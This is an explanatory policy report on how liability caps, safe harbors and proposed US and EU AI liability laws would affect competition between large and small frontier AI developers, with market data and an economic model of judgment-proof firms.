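# Liability caps, safe harbors and market concentration in frontier AI

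## Caps, safe harbors and the firms they would protect

A liability cap is a legal limit on the total a firm must pay for harm it has caused. A safe harbor protects a firm that meets stated conditions from some or all lawsuits. Lawmakers and companies have proposed both for frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Critics argue that a cap would protect the largest firms and burden their smaller competitors, because the largest firms have the most to lose in court and can most easily afford the safety requirements that come with the cap. Defenders answer that without a cap, liability for a single catastrophe could bankrupt a start-up or a group that gives its model away, while a company with a hundred billion dollars might survive it.

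The dispute is about which firms enter, stay in and leave the market, not whether caps lead to more accidents. Both sides can be right, since they often have different firms in mind.

### How victims can sue a developer today

In the United States, the starting point is tort law, the mostly judge-made rules under which injured people sue for compensation. Each state has its own version. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that tort law covers AI developers without any special statute, because everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property.

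Under negligence, a firm is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose researchers prompt a new model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The owners would have to show that the company was careless, that its carelessness caused their losses, and that losses of this kind were foreseeable. Courts treat a breach of a safety statute, or of the industry's own standards, as strong evidence of carelessness. Cases where a criminal misuses the model are harder to predict. Some courts may find the misuse foreseeable and let a jury decide whether the safeguards were adequate, while others may protect the developer from liability, much as states have split over suits against gun makers.

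Product liability applies to companies that sell defective goods. Lawyers often call it strict, but it mixes strict and negligence-like standards, and the mix varies by state. It applies to an AI developer only if the court treats the model as a product. As of 2024, most courts that had considered whether software is a product had ruled that it isn't, unless it was part of a physical object. That may be changing. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. A European Union directive that takes effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

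Strict liability makes a firm liable for harm it causes, even if it was not careless. Courts reserve it for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping a tiger. They consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is. Training frontier models might qualify, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely add to the list and usually decline to apply the doctrine to dangerous objects that have left the maker's control. That second limit seems to fit open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run and alter them. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Legislatures could impose it instead. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*,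 Kahn (2026) found that the idea was gaining support in October 2026.

No general cap applies to any of these claims. Courts base compensation on the victim's loss, regardless of the model's price or its maker's revenue. Some states limit particular kinds of damages, such as punitive damages, but not the total for an accident. In practice, judges sometimes find ways to restrict liability they consider enormous or indeterminate, and no firm can pay more than it has. Each company's wealth therefore already acts as a rough cap, which varies widely between companies. A firm with too few assets to pay the damages a court would award is called judgment-proof.

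### Five instruments

Proposals to protect developers draw on five legal devices, which commentators often run together.

| Instrument | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Limits the total a firm must pay; victims can still sue and win | The Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 lets a US shipowner who was not personally at fault limit many claims to the value of the ship after the accident, plus its pending freight |
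| Safe harbor | Protects a firm from some or all lawsuits while it meets stated conditions | The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 spares a website damages for its users' copyright infringement if, among other conditions, it removes the material on notice |
| Full immunity | Bars a whole class of suits, with no safety duties in exchange | Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars most suits against websites over what their users post |
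| Channeling | Places all liability for an accident on one party, usually the operator, and frees its suppliers | International nuclear conventions make the operator of a power plant liable and free the company that built the reactor |
| Preemption | Overrides state law, including state lawsuits, with federal law | In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the US Supreme Court held that a federal safety standard overrode a state suit over a car without an airbag |

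A liability cap changes only the amount a firm pays, and only if the firm would otherwise have paid more. A safe harbor instead makes compliance with safety regulations a sufficient defense, at least in the suits it covers. Courts ordinarily treat such compliance as necessary for avoiding liability but not sufficient, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. The value of a safe harbor to a firm therefore depends on whether the firm can meet the conditions, and at what cost.

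Channeling determines who pays damages and need not reduce the total. The choice matters a good deal in AI, where the company that trained a model, the cloud provider that hosts it, the business that customized it and the user who gave it a task may all have contributed to the same accident. Preemption can amount to anything from a uniform national rule to near-immunity, depending on what Congress puts in place of the state suits it removes. Legislatures also combine these devices, as in the many countries whose nuclear laws pair channeling with a cap.

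### The frontier market in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the market. Meta joined them at the frontier in October 2026 with a closed model, Muse Wonder (Patience, 2026, *Patience on AI*). Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a company filing (described in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to a leaked figure (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). The two companies' figures are not quite comparable because, when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only the part it receives (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*).

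In a dispute about lawsuits, these firms' assets matter as much as their earnings. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Either company could pay a very large court award.

Developers seldom publish the cost of a single training run, so this section uses broader spending totals. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that the industry was spending on model development at a rate of $102.5 billion a year in 2026, according to a Chinese press report, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than its revenue, and has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Vipra and Korinek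 (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, had predicted a similar pattern. They argued that because training is a huge fixed cost and serving one more customer is cheap, the frontier tends toward a few firms, with more competition behind it. If they are right, much of the concentration would exist under any liability rule.

Revenue drops steeply below the leaders. You and Bye found that every other dedicated model developer had revenue under $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026, including the French company Mistral, the Chinese labs and Elon Musk's xAI before SpaceX acquired it. Anthropic and OpenAI take about 89% of revenue among AI start-ups, a group that excludes Google and Meta, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*.

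Open models account for 19% of corporate AI usage but only 4% of spending, according to the survey in Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on corporate AI spending. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. Price accounts for most of the difference, because open models cost businesses about $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments in which developers bill), against $0.70 for closed ones. Chinese models take 89% of what US companies spend on open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi alone has 61%, DeepSeek has 15% and Zhipu's GLM has 11%, while Meta's Llama, the most popular American model, has 7%. Some open-weight developers are large companies. Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model three days after it released Muse Wonder, and Amazon released its first open model in early December.

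Other companies build on models someone else trained. Menlo Ventures puts the market for AI applications at $77.3 billion a year, including the leading developers' own products. In coding, the largest category, the leading developers' agents account for $24 billion and everyone else's tools for $10 billion. Many companies that build on these models only send requests to them, but some alter them. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news article on the Menlo survey, gives the example of Cursor, an American coding company that starts from a Chinese open model and trains it further. About 10% of AI developers now do some training of this kind, and nine in ten of those rely on outside partners for it.

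### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The simplest measure is the combined share of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share, which gives large firms extra weight. A market with ten equal firms scores 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The US Department of Justice's merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

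Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* estimates shares of worldwide revenue from language models in the first quarter of 2026: Anthropic 31.4%, OpenAI 29.0%, Google 12.1% and Microsoft 7.2%. The top four together had 79.7%. Their squares come to

31.4² + 29.0² + 12.1² + 7.2² ≈ 986 + 841 + 146 + 52 = 2,025

and the eight smaller firms on the list add about 50, for an index near 2,075. The estimate may be somewhat high. It implies that Anthropic took in about $6.5 billion that quarter, whereas the growth rates Nolan reports imply about $4.8 billion. With the lower figure the index falls to roughly 1,930, which is still above the line.

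The choice of market changes the result far more than an error of that size. In the narrower business of selling companies direct access to models through programming interfaces, Menlo Ventures puts Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%, and those three shares alone produce an index above 4,000. Counterpoint Research also counts monthly users, and Meta ranks first by that measure with a billion, though it has only 1.4% of revenue. An index based on users is about 1,600, below the Justice Department's threshold. *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (吕, 2026) reports that by November 1, Chinese models had processed more tokens than American ones for 27 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a platform through which developers reach hundreds of models. Revenue is the better guide to which firms could pay a judgment or a compliance bill, though usage is probably more useful for judging whose models might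 be involved in an accident.

The leaders' positions have also been unstable. OpenAI was clearly ahead in 2023 and has since fallen behind Anthropic. Google's share of companies' spending on direct model access dropped from 21% to 9% within a year, but by early December Forlini described its newest model as taking share again. Incumbents, the few large developers already established at the frontier, trade places much more often than a new company joins them.

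### Three kinds of small firm

Both sides of the dispute say they speak for small firms, and the phrase covers companies in quite different positions.

Would-be frontier developers, which want to train models that compete with the best, need billions of dollars from investors before they have much revenue. They therefore care about anything that makes investors nervous, including unlimited legal risk. They also care about fixed compliance costs, which do not grow with a firm's sales. A safe harbor with expensive conditions could reduce the legal risk but raise these fixed costs.

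Open-weight developers, whatever their resources, give up control of a model when they publish it. They cannot withdraw it from someone who has already downloaded it, or monitor what that person does with it. An unconditional liability cap would cover them as well as any other developer. But if protection depends on monitoring users or cutting off dangerous ones, a closed-model start-up could qualify and an open-weight developer could not, however careful it was before release.

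Firms that adapt or deploy models mostly worry about which party the victim will sue. Channeling all liability to the developer would protect these firms, but the developer would be liable even if it had released the model for free and earned nothing from the harmful use. Channeling it to the deployer would do the reverse. Heavier liability for developers could also hurt the firms that use their models. Kahn lists as one drawback of strict liability that it might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business, presumably because a developer that must pay for what customers do with its model has a reason to do the work itself.

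When a statute defines frontier developers by training compute, training cost or revenue, most deployers fall outside both its duties and its protection. If the statute also limits what a victim can collect from the developer, the deployer becomes the obvious next defendant.

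## What recent bills and proposals offer, and to whom

US legislatures have so far been more willing to impose safety duties on frontier developers than to protect them from lawsuits. Illinois considered both in 2026. A bill to shield developers from suits over the worst disasters stalled in committee in May. In July the governor signed a different bill that requires safety plans and audits without changing victims' right to sue. Both bills target developers of the largest models, so a small firm would not get the first bill's protection but would be exempt from most of the second bill's duties.

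### Proposals that would protect developers

| Measure | Who qualifies | Protection | Conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or over $100 million of computing | No liability for disasters with 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | No intent or recklessness; a published safety protocol and transparency report | Stalled in the state Senate since May 2026 |
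| Dean Ball's certification scheme | Frontier developers that opt in | No tort liability for other people's misuse of a model | Yearly audits by a licensed private body | Policy proposal, 2025 |
| California SB 813 | AI developers that opt in | A defense in suits over injury and property damage | Certification by a state-approved private body | Did not pass in 2025 |
| RISE Act (US Senate) | Developers of AI tools for licensed professionals | Immunity for the tool's errors in professional work | Public documentation of the model and its known failures | Introduced June 2025; not law as of August 2026 |
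| Cristian Trout's nuclear-style liability | Frontier developers | A cap on liability for catastrophes | Strict liability up to the cap; compulsory insurance | Academic proposal, 2024 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, makes the broadest offer. It is a safe harbor rather than a cap, because a developer that met the conditions would owe nothing for a "critical harm". The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. It must also reach the size in the table. Ordinary law still covers smaller accidents, so a careless developer could owe full compensation for an accident that killed 99 people but nothing for one that killed 100.

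A developer would lose the shield only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (roughly, by knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway). Negligence would no longer be enough to make it liable. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that this sets the bar very low, since the law usually ignores a firm's state of mind when the activity is highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the conditions very weak for near-total protection.

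The bill's text mostly supports Weil's claim. The developer must publish a protocol describing how it tests for and limits catastrophic risk, and a report on the results for each new model. It may redact trade secrets from both. It must follow the protocol before it releases the model, but the text does not make the shield depend on following it afterwards, although the protocol must cover monitoring. A developer could also skip the paperwork for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated.

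Several shortcuts would help companies that have compliance departments. A developer with a suitable protocol could qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI or by letting a federal agency test its models. Complying with a "substantially similar" law in another state would also qualify a developer, so a company that already follows California's frontier AI law might have gained the Illinois shield with almost no extra work.

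Open-weight developers could also qualify if their models were large enough. A protocol has to cover monitoring for harm only to the extent that the developer deploys the model itself, so a company that published its weights would not have to monitor copies run by others.

OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. The sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability, according to PPC Land (2026). The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, after several deadline extensions. The official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists no action since.

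Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a narrower exchange in 2025. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers against them. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of its model, but would remain liable for harm the model caused without misuse. It would lose this immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the government could revoke the license of a certifier that ignored violations. A California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar system. The state attorney general would have approved the certifiers, and a developer facing a suit could have used its certificate as a defense. SB 813 had no minimum model size, so a small developer could have applied if it could afford the process.

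The argument for such exchanges is that immunity lets companies be more open about their practices, since what they disclose can't expose them to a lawsuit. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report from the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes immunity as a carrot for accepting audits and disclosure, and ordinary liability as the stick. The argument fits Ball's scheme better than SB 3444, under which no outsider would have to check what the developer published.

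Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act covers everyday errors rather than disasters. If a doctor relied on an AI tool that misread a scan, the developer would be immune and the patient would have to sue the doctor. In return, the developer must publish a model card, summarizing the model's abilities and test results, and a specification of how the model should behave. It must also warn professionals about known failures. The bill excludes self-driving vehicles and gives no immunity for reckless or willful misconduct, according to NBC News.

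The RISE Act has no size threshold, so a two-person company that sells software to radiologists could qualify as easily as Google. But it would in effect channel liability for errors to the deployers, the professionals who use the tools, many of whom run small businesses.

In 2024 Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, proposed channeling liability to frontier developers instead. Their liability would be "limited, strict, and exclusive", on the model of US law for nuclear power. Victims of a catastrophe could collect without showing that the developer was careless, but only up to a cap, and they could sue nobody else. Developers would have to carry insurance for these claims. This is the best proposal in the table for deployers, because it frees them from all liability for catastrophes. Developers would get less from it than from SB 3444, because they could not defend themselves by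 showing that they took care, and they would pay for insurance even if no accident ever happened.

### Laws and bills that add duties or liability

| Measure | Who it covers | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework, outside audits, incident reports, fees | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
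| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Developers and deployers of almost any AI system | Product liability claims under federal law | Introduced September 2025; not law as of August 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (US House) | Developers of AI agents | Liability for harm even if the developer took reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Liability for defects without proof of carelessness | Applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026 |

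The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, starts at the same 10²⁶ operations as SB 3444, but adds a revenue threshold for the expensive duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also write and follow a risk framework, report regularly on the dangers of models they use internally, and hire an independent auditor every year. The law counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid these duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

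Large developers also split the state's cost of running the program. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the version the Senate passed, sets civil penalties only for large developers, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller frontier developer that ignored its duties would apparently face no fine under that section. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that California and New York use the same two thresholds, though neither requires an outside audit.

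SB 315 offers developers nothing in exchange for compliance. It creates no new right to sue, but the engrossed text preserves every existing right and remedy, so a developer could pass all its audits and still lose a negligence case. A failed audit might help the plaintiff, as evidence that the developer breached a safety statute. The audit requirement does not apply to firms under $500 million.

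The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, has no comparable threshold. It would allow suits over defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and unreasonably dangerous products, according to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager*. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) that the bill defines an AI system as any software that uses algorithms or machine learning to make or assist in decisions. That definition covers many small companies' products.

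One clause could push business toward the incumbents by giving deployers a reason to prefer wealthy suppliers. It lets a deployer who is sued ask the court to dismiss the case if the developer is available and solvent. A hospital that buys from OpenAI could probably rely on this, but one that runs a model from a start-up with no assets, or from a lab no court can reach, might have to pay the damages itself.

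Foreign developers would also have to name an agent who can receive legal papers before offering a system in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*. Those that failed to do so could not deploy there. It isn't obvious how the rule would apply to the Chinese open models that US companies already use, since anyone can download the weights.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make it easier for third parties to sue the developer when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, does harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It would impose what amounts to strict liability, since the developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent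 blame unclear*. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy put forward a narrower bill the same month, aimed at developers that fail to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. It would make both developers and operators liable, with civil and criminal penalties, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

The new European directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, though a court may presume either point when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers injuries and losses of personal property or data, so a bank or a power company would have to rely on other law. The 1985 directive it replaces let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries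 from identical defective items, at no less than €70 million. The new directive drops that option, so European product liability law is moving away from caps.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Volunteers who publish a model for free are therefore exempt, but a company that gives away its model weights to attract customers for paid hosting probably isn't, because its purpose is commercial. A business that builds an exempt model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects.

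Small firms get much less. They owe victims the same compensation as anyone else, but a small company that supplies software as a component can agree with the manufacturer that the manufacturer won't seek reimbursement from it for what the manufacturer pays victims. How much this helps depends on the small company's bargaining power.

### The federal drafts of 2026

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for AI's creators to be liable for what they build, Stanciuc reports. Lawyers are less sure that existing law is adequate. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on how careful developers must be or how responsibility is divided between developers and users.

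The drafts in Congress would mostly leave the right to sue unchanged or make suing easier. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. It would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development but preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The override would end after three years. Large frontier developers would have to hire licensed private organizations to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. These organizations resemble the certifiers in Ball's scheme, but developers would not get the immunity that was meant to attract them to certification. Ball has also drafted a federal statute that would preserve the common law.

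Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers and allow strict liability claims. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the bill would override some state AI rules but let states give more protection than the federal law does.

The bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating is harder to judge because they had published no text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, let the government block an unsafe release, and override state AI laws. If "state AI laws" turns out to include lawsuits as well as statutes, the bill could shield developers from liability even if it never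 uses the word "shield".

None of these plans is close to becoming law. As of August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills, showed only one enacted measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its two-year term ends in early January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Thresholds for shields and thresholds for duties

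A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is in practice a threshold of money. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second if it runs at 40% of its rated speed. A training run of that size therefore takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips do the work for less. The two tests in SB 3444, operations and cost, thus pick out much the same companies, those that can spend something like $100 million on one model.

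| Firm | SB 3444's shield | SB 315's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Available | All |
| Frontier developer with lower revenue | Available | Basic reports |
| Developer below 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Not available | None |
| Business that only uses another firm's model | Not available | None |

The high threshold in SB 315 helps the firms in the bottom half of the table by sparing them an expense that their larger rivals bear, but the high threshold in SB 3444 puts them at a disadvantage. For example, suppose two developers make the same careless mistake, one with a model that cost $400 million and the other with a model that cost $40 million, and terrorists use each model to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. If the first developer has published its reports, the victims' families can't recover damages from it. They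 can sue the second developer, which would not have qualified for the same protection even if it had published identical reports.

Even if small models are unlikely to cause such disasters, that is no reason to exclude their developers from the scheme. A supporter of the bill could argue that these developers lose little by being left out, but if the risk is negligible, including them would also take almost nothing from victims. The risk may also grow, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing, partly by training small models on the output of large ones.

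The threshold would also have helped well-funded start-ups, which can train a frontier model long before they earn $500 million a year. Such a firm would have had the full shield from SB 3444 and only the basic duties from SB 315, a better position than OpenAI's or Google's. The firms with the most to complain about are those training models somewhat below the Illinois threshold. PPC Land points out that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10²⁵ operations. A developer between the two thresholds would have the European safety duties without the Illinois protection.

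Firms that adapt someone else's model are hard to classify under these bills. SB 315 counts the original training together with any later modifications, so on a literal reading a start-up that fine-tunes a very large open model could become a frontier developer. Its duties would be light unless it had high revenue. SB 3444 has no such rule, so a court would have to decide whether fine-tuning a model counts as training it.

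The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has proposed a model bill with almost the same threshold as SB 3444 but the opposite purpose. According to the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the bill also starts at 10²⁶ operations and defines catastrophe by 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, among other tests. But it would make developers above the compute threshold strictly liable for all such harm, with no cap. Developers below the threshold would stay under ordinary law, and deployers would be exempt from the new liability. The bill would also void contracts that make a customer cover a frontier developer's losses.

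That design spares most small firms. The summary lists start-ups among the parties that would not be liable, but the threshold is based on computing, not revenue, so a start-up that trained a frontier model would presumably be covered. A frontier developer that published its weights would also be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any copy or derivative, including versions it had never seen, for five years after release.

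## How a cap divides its benefit between rich and poor firms

A firm can qualify for a liability cap and still gain nothing from it, because its wealth may already limit what victims can collect.

### The payment formula

Let p be the chance that a firm's model causes a catastrophe in a given year, D the damage, W the firm's wealth and C the cap. If the courts would hold the firm liable, its expected payment each year is

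p × min(D, W, C),

the chance of the accident times the smallest of the three amounts. Without a cap, the expected payment is p × min(D, W). A cap therefore saves a firm money only if it is lower than both the damage and the firm's wealth. Wealth here means everything that victims could reach, including any insurance.

Two hypothetical firms each have a 0.1% chance a year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, and the law caps liability at $20 billion.

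The large firm is worth $500 billion and has revenue of $50 billion a year. Without the cap, it can expect to pay $100 million a year (0.1% × $100 billion), or 0.2% of its revenue. The cap reduces this to $20 million, or 0.04%.

The small firm is worth $1 billion and has revenue of $100 million. With or without the cap, it can expect to pay 0.1% × $1 billion = $1 million a year, or 1% of its revenue.

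The table gives expected yearly payments for these two firms, two others in between, and a much lower cap.

| Firm's wealth | No cap | $20 billion cap | $500 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $20 million | $0.5 million |
| $500 billion | $100 million | $20 million | $0.5 million |

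Anthropic and OpenAI could each probably pay $100 billion, so they would save about as much as the firm in the bottom row.

How the benefit is divided depends heavily on the level of the cap. A $500 million cap would save the small firm 0.5% of its revenue and the large firm about 0.2%. Full immunity, which is in effect a cap of zero, would save the small firm 1% and the large firm 0.2%. So if both firms run the same risk, a liability shield like the one in Illinois's SB 3444 is worth more dollars to the large firm but a bigger share of revenue to the small one. But the small firm has to qualify, and SB 3444's threshold would have excluded many small developers.

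A cap on catastrophic liability doesn't limit what a firm owes in ordinary lawsuits. If a chatbot's bad advice costs its users $50 million, either firm would owe the whole amount, which is half the small firm's yearly revenue and 0.1% of the large firm's.

The formula also covers only one year, while a start-up's investors care about later ones. If they see a 5% chance that the small firm will grow as big as the large one, the firm's expected liability from that outcome is 5% × $100 million = $5 million a year, and the $20 billion cap would remove $4 million of it. An entrant can therefore have reason to want a cap that does nothing for it today, though an incumbent gets the same benefit immediately and with certainty.

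How much the cap affects competition depends on the chance of an accident, which is very uncertain. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the cap saves the large firm an expected $80 million a year, which is little compared with what a company like Anthropic spends. At 1%, it would save $800 million, or 1.6% of revenue, which is enough to influence the firm's prices.

### Whether risk comes with the model or with sales

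The example assumes that both firms have the same chance of causing a catastrophe, although one sells 500 times as much as the other. That makes sense if each model carries the same risk regardless of how many people use it. If risk grows in proportion to sales, the small firm's chance is 0.1% ÷ 500 = 0.0002% a year. Its expected payment is then 0.0002% × $1 billion = $2,000, or 0.002% of its revenue.

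| Expected payment as a share of revenue | Large firm | Small firm, if risk comes with each model | Small firm, if risk grows with sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.2% | 1% | 0.002% |
| $20 billion cap | 0.04% | 1% | 0.002% |

Which firm bears the heavier burden without a cap depends on this assumption. The small firm's burden is five times the large firm's if every model carries the same risk regardless of sales, but the large firm's is a hundred times the small firm's if risk grows with sales. The burdens are equal when the small firm's chance of an accident is one-fifth of the large firm's.

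The cap favors the large firm in both cases, because it lowers that firm's costs by 0.16% of revenue and leaves the small firm's unchanged. Where the small firm already had the heavier burden, it goes from bearing five times the large firm's burden to bearing 25 times, because the large firm's burden falls. Where the small firm had the lighter burden, the large firm's burden falls from 100 times the small firm's to 20 times.

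AI probably falls somewhere in between, depending on the kind of accident. A model that escapes during testing, or that thieves steal and misuse, can do great damage before it has any customers. Everyday errors increase with use. Deliberate misuse is harder to place, because more customers mean more potential criminals, but a terrorist needs only one account and may prefer the developer with the weakest safeguards. For catastrophes of the sort SB 3444 covered, a small firm with an equally capable model could easily have more than one-fifth of a large firm's risk, though a firm with a much less capable model might have far less.

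### Why liability can favor small firms

Economists have studied the opposite possibility, that liability drives large firms out of dangerous businesses and draws small ones in. The argument starts from the judgment-proof problem, which Steven Shavell analyzed in 1986. A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it, because victims will bear part of the loss.

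That unpaid loss also works as a subsidy. If the small firm in the example causes a $100 billion accident, it pays $1 billion and its victims bear the other $99 billion. Their expected loss is $99 million a year, almost as much as the firm's entire revenue. If the firm had to cover that loss, it would probably close. The law professor LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, complains that businesses with enough capital and insurance to meet their obligations are at a disadvantage against those without.

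van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, worked out what this does to a whole industry. Their firms are strictly liable for accidents but lose at most what they are worth. They compete on price, enter and leave freely, and have no insurance. Investors put money into a firm only if its price covers its liability as well as a normal return.

Suppose a plant costs $1 million and has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $10 million of damage. A company with one plant goes bankrupt after an accident and loses $1 million, so its expected liability is $10,000 a year. A company with five plants is five times as likely to have an accident and loses $5 million when one happens, so its expected liability is $50,000 a year per plant. A company with ten or more plants can pay for the full damage, so its expected liability is $100,000 a year per plant.

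The one-plant company can therefore charge the lowest price. Van ’t Veld and colleagues prove that only the smallest firms survive if large firms are no better at making things or at preventing accidents. Their model doesn't include a cap, but if the law limited liability to $2 million an accident, the ten-plant company would owe $20,000 per plant instead of $100,000, and most of the small company's advantage would disappear.

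The result reverses if large firms are much better at preventing accidents. Let q be the yearly accident rate per unit of output and k the size of the firm. The condition is

(∂q/∂k) × (k/q) ≤ −1

at every size and every level of safety spending per unit. In words, a firm that doubles in size must at least halve its accident rate per unit, so that its total number of accidents doesn't rise. Liability then favors large firms, whatever the pattern of damage. They have no more accidents than small firms and can spread the cost of each one over more sales.

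The two cases in the AI example also differed in this assumption. The condition holds if risk comes with each model, because a company can then sell to more customers without having more accidents, but it fails if risk grows with sales.

Liability can favor large firms even when the condition fails, but small changes can then overturn the outcome. In one of the paper's illustrations, a slight shift toward bigger accidents turns an industry with a single large firm into one made up entirely of the smallest firms.

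Van ’t Veld and colleagues used data on American workplace injuries to test whether real industries meet the condition, and the results were inconclusive. In 1994, construction sites with 50 to 249 workers had about twice the injury rate of sites with ten or fewer, and about three times the rate of sites with 1,000 or more. The strongest evidence of economies of scale came from metal producers around 1970. Workers at plants with 50 to 99 employees were almost 20 times as likely to be injured as those at plants with 2,500 or more, but the condition required a factor of about 25.

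AI may come closer to meeting it. A developer that builds a good filter for dangerous requests can apply it to a billion queries for little more than it costs to cover a million. But a filter that stops the same fraction of attacks lets more through when there are more attackers, so even a cheap safeguard doesn't guarantee that total risk stays flat.

### Small firms in hazardous industries

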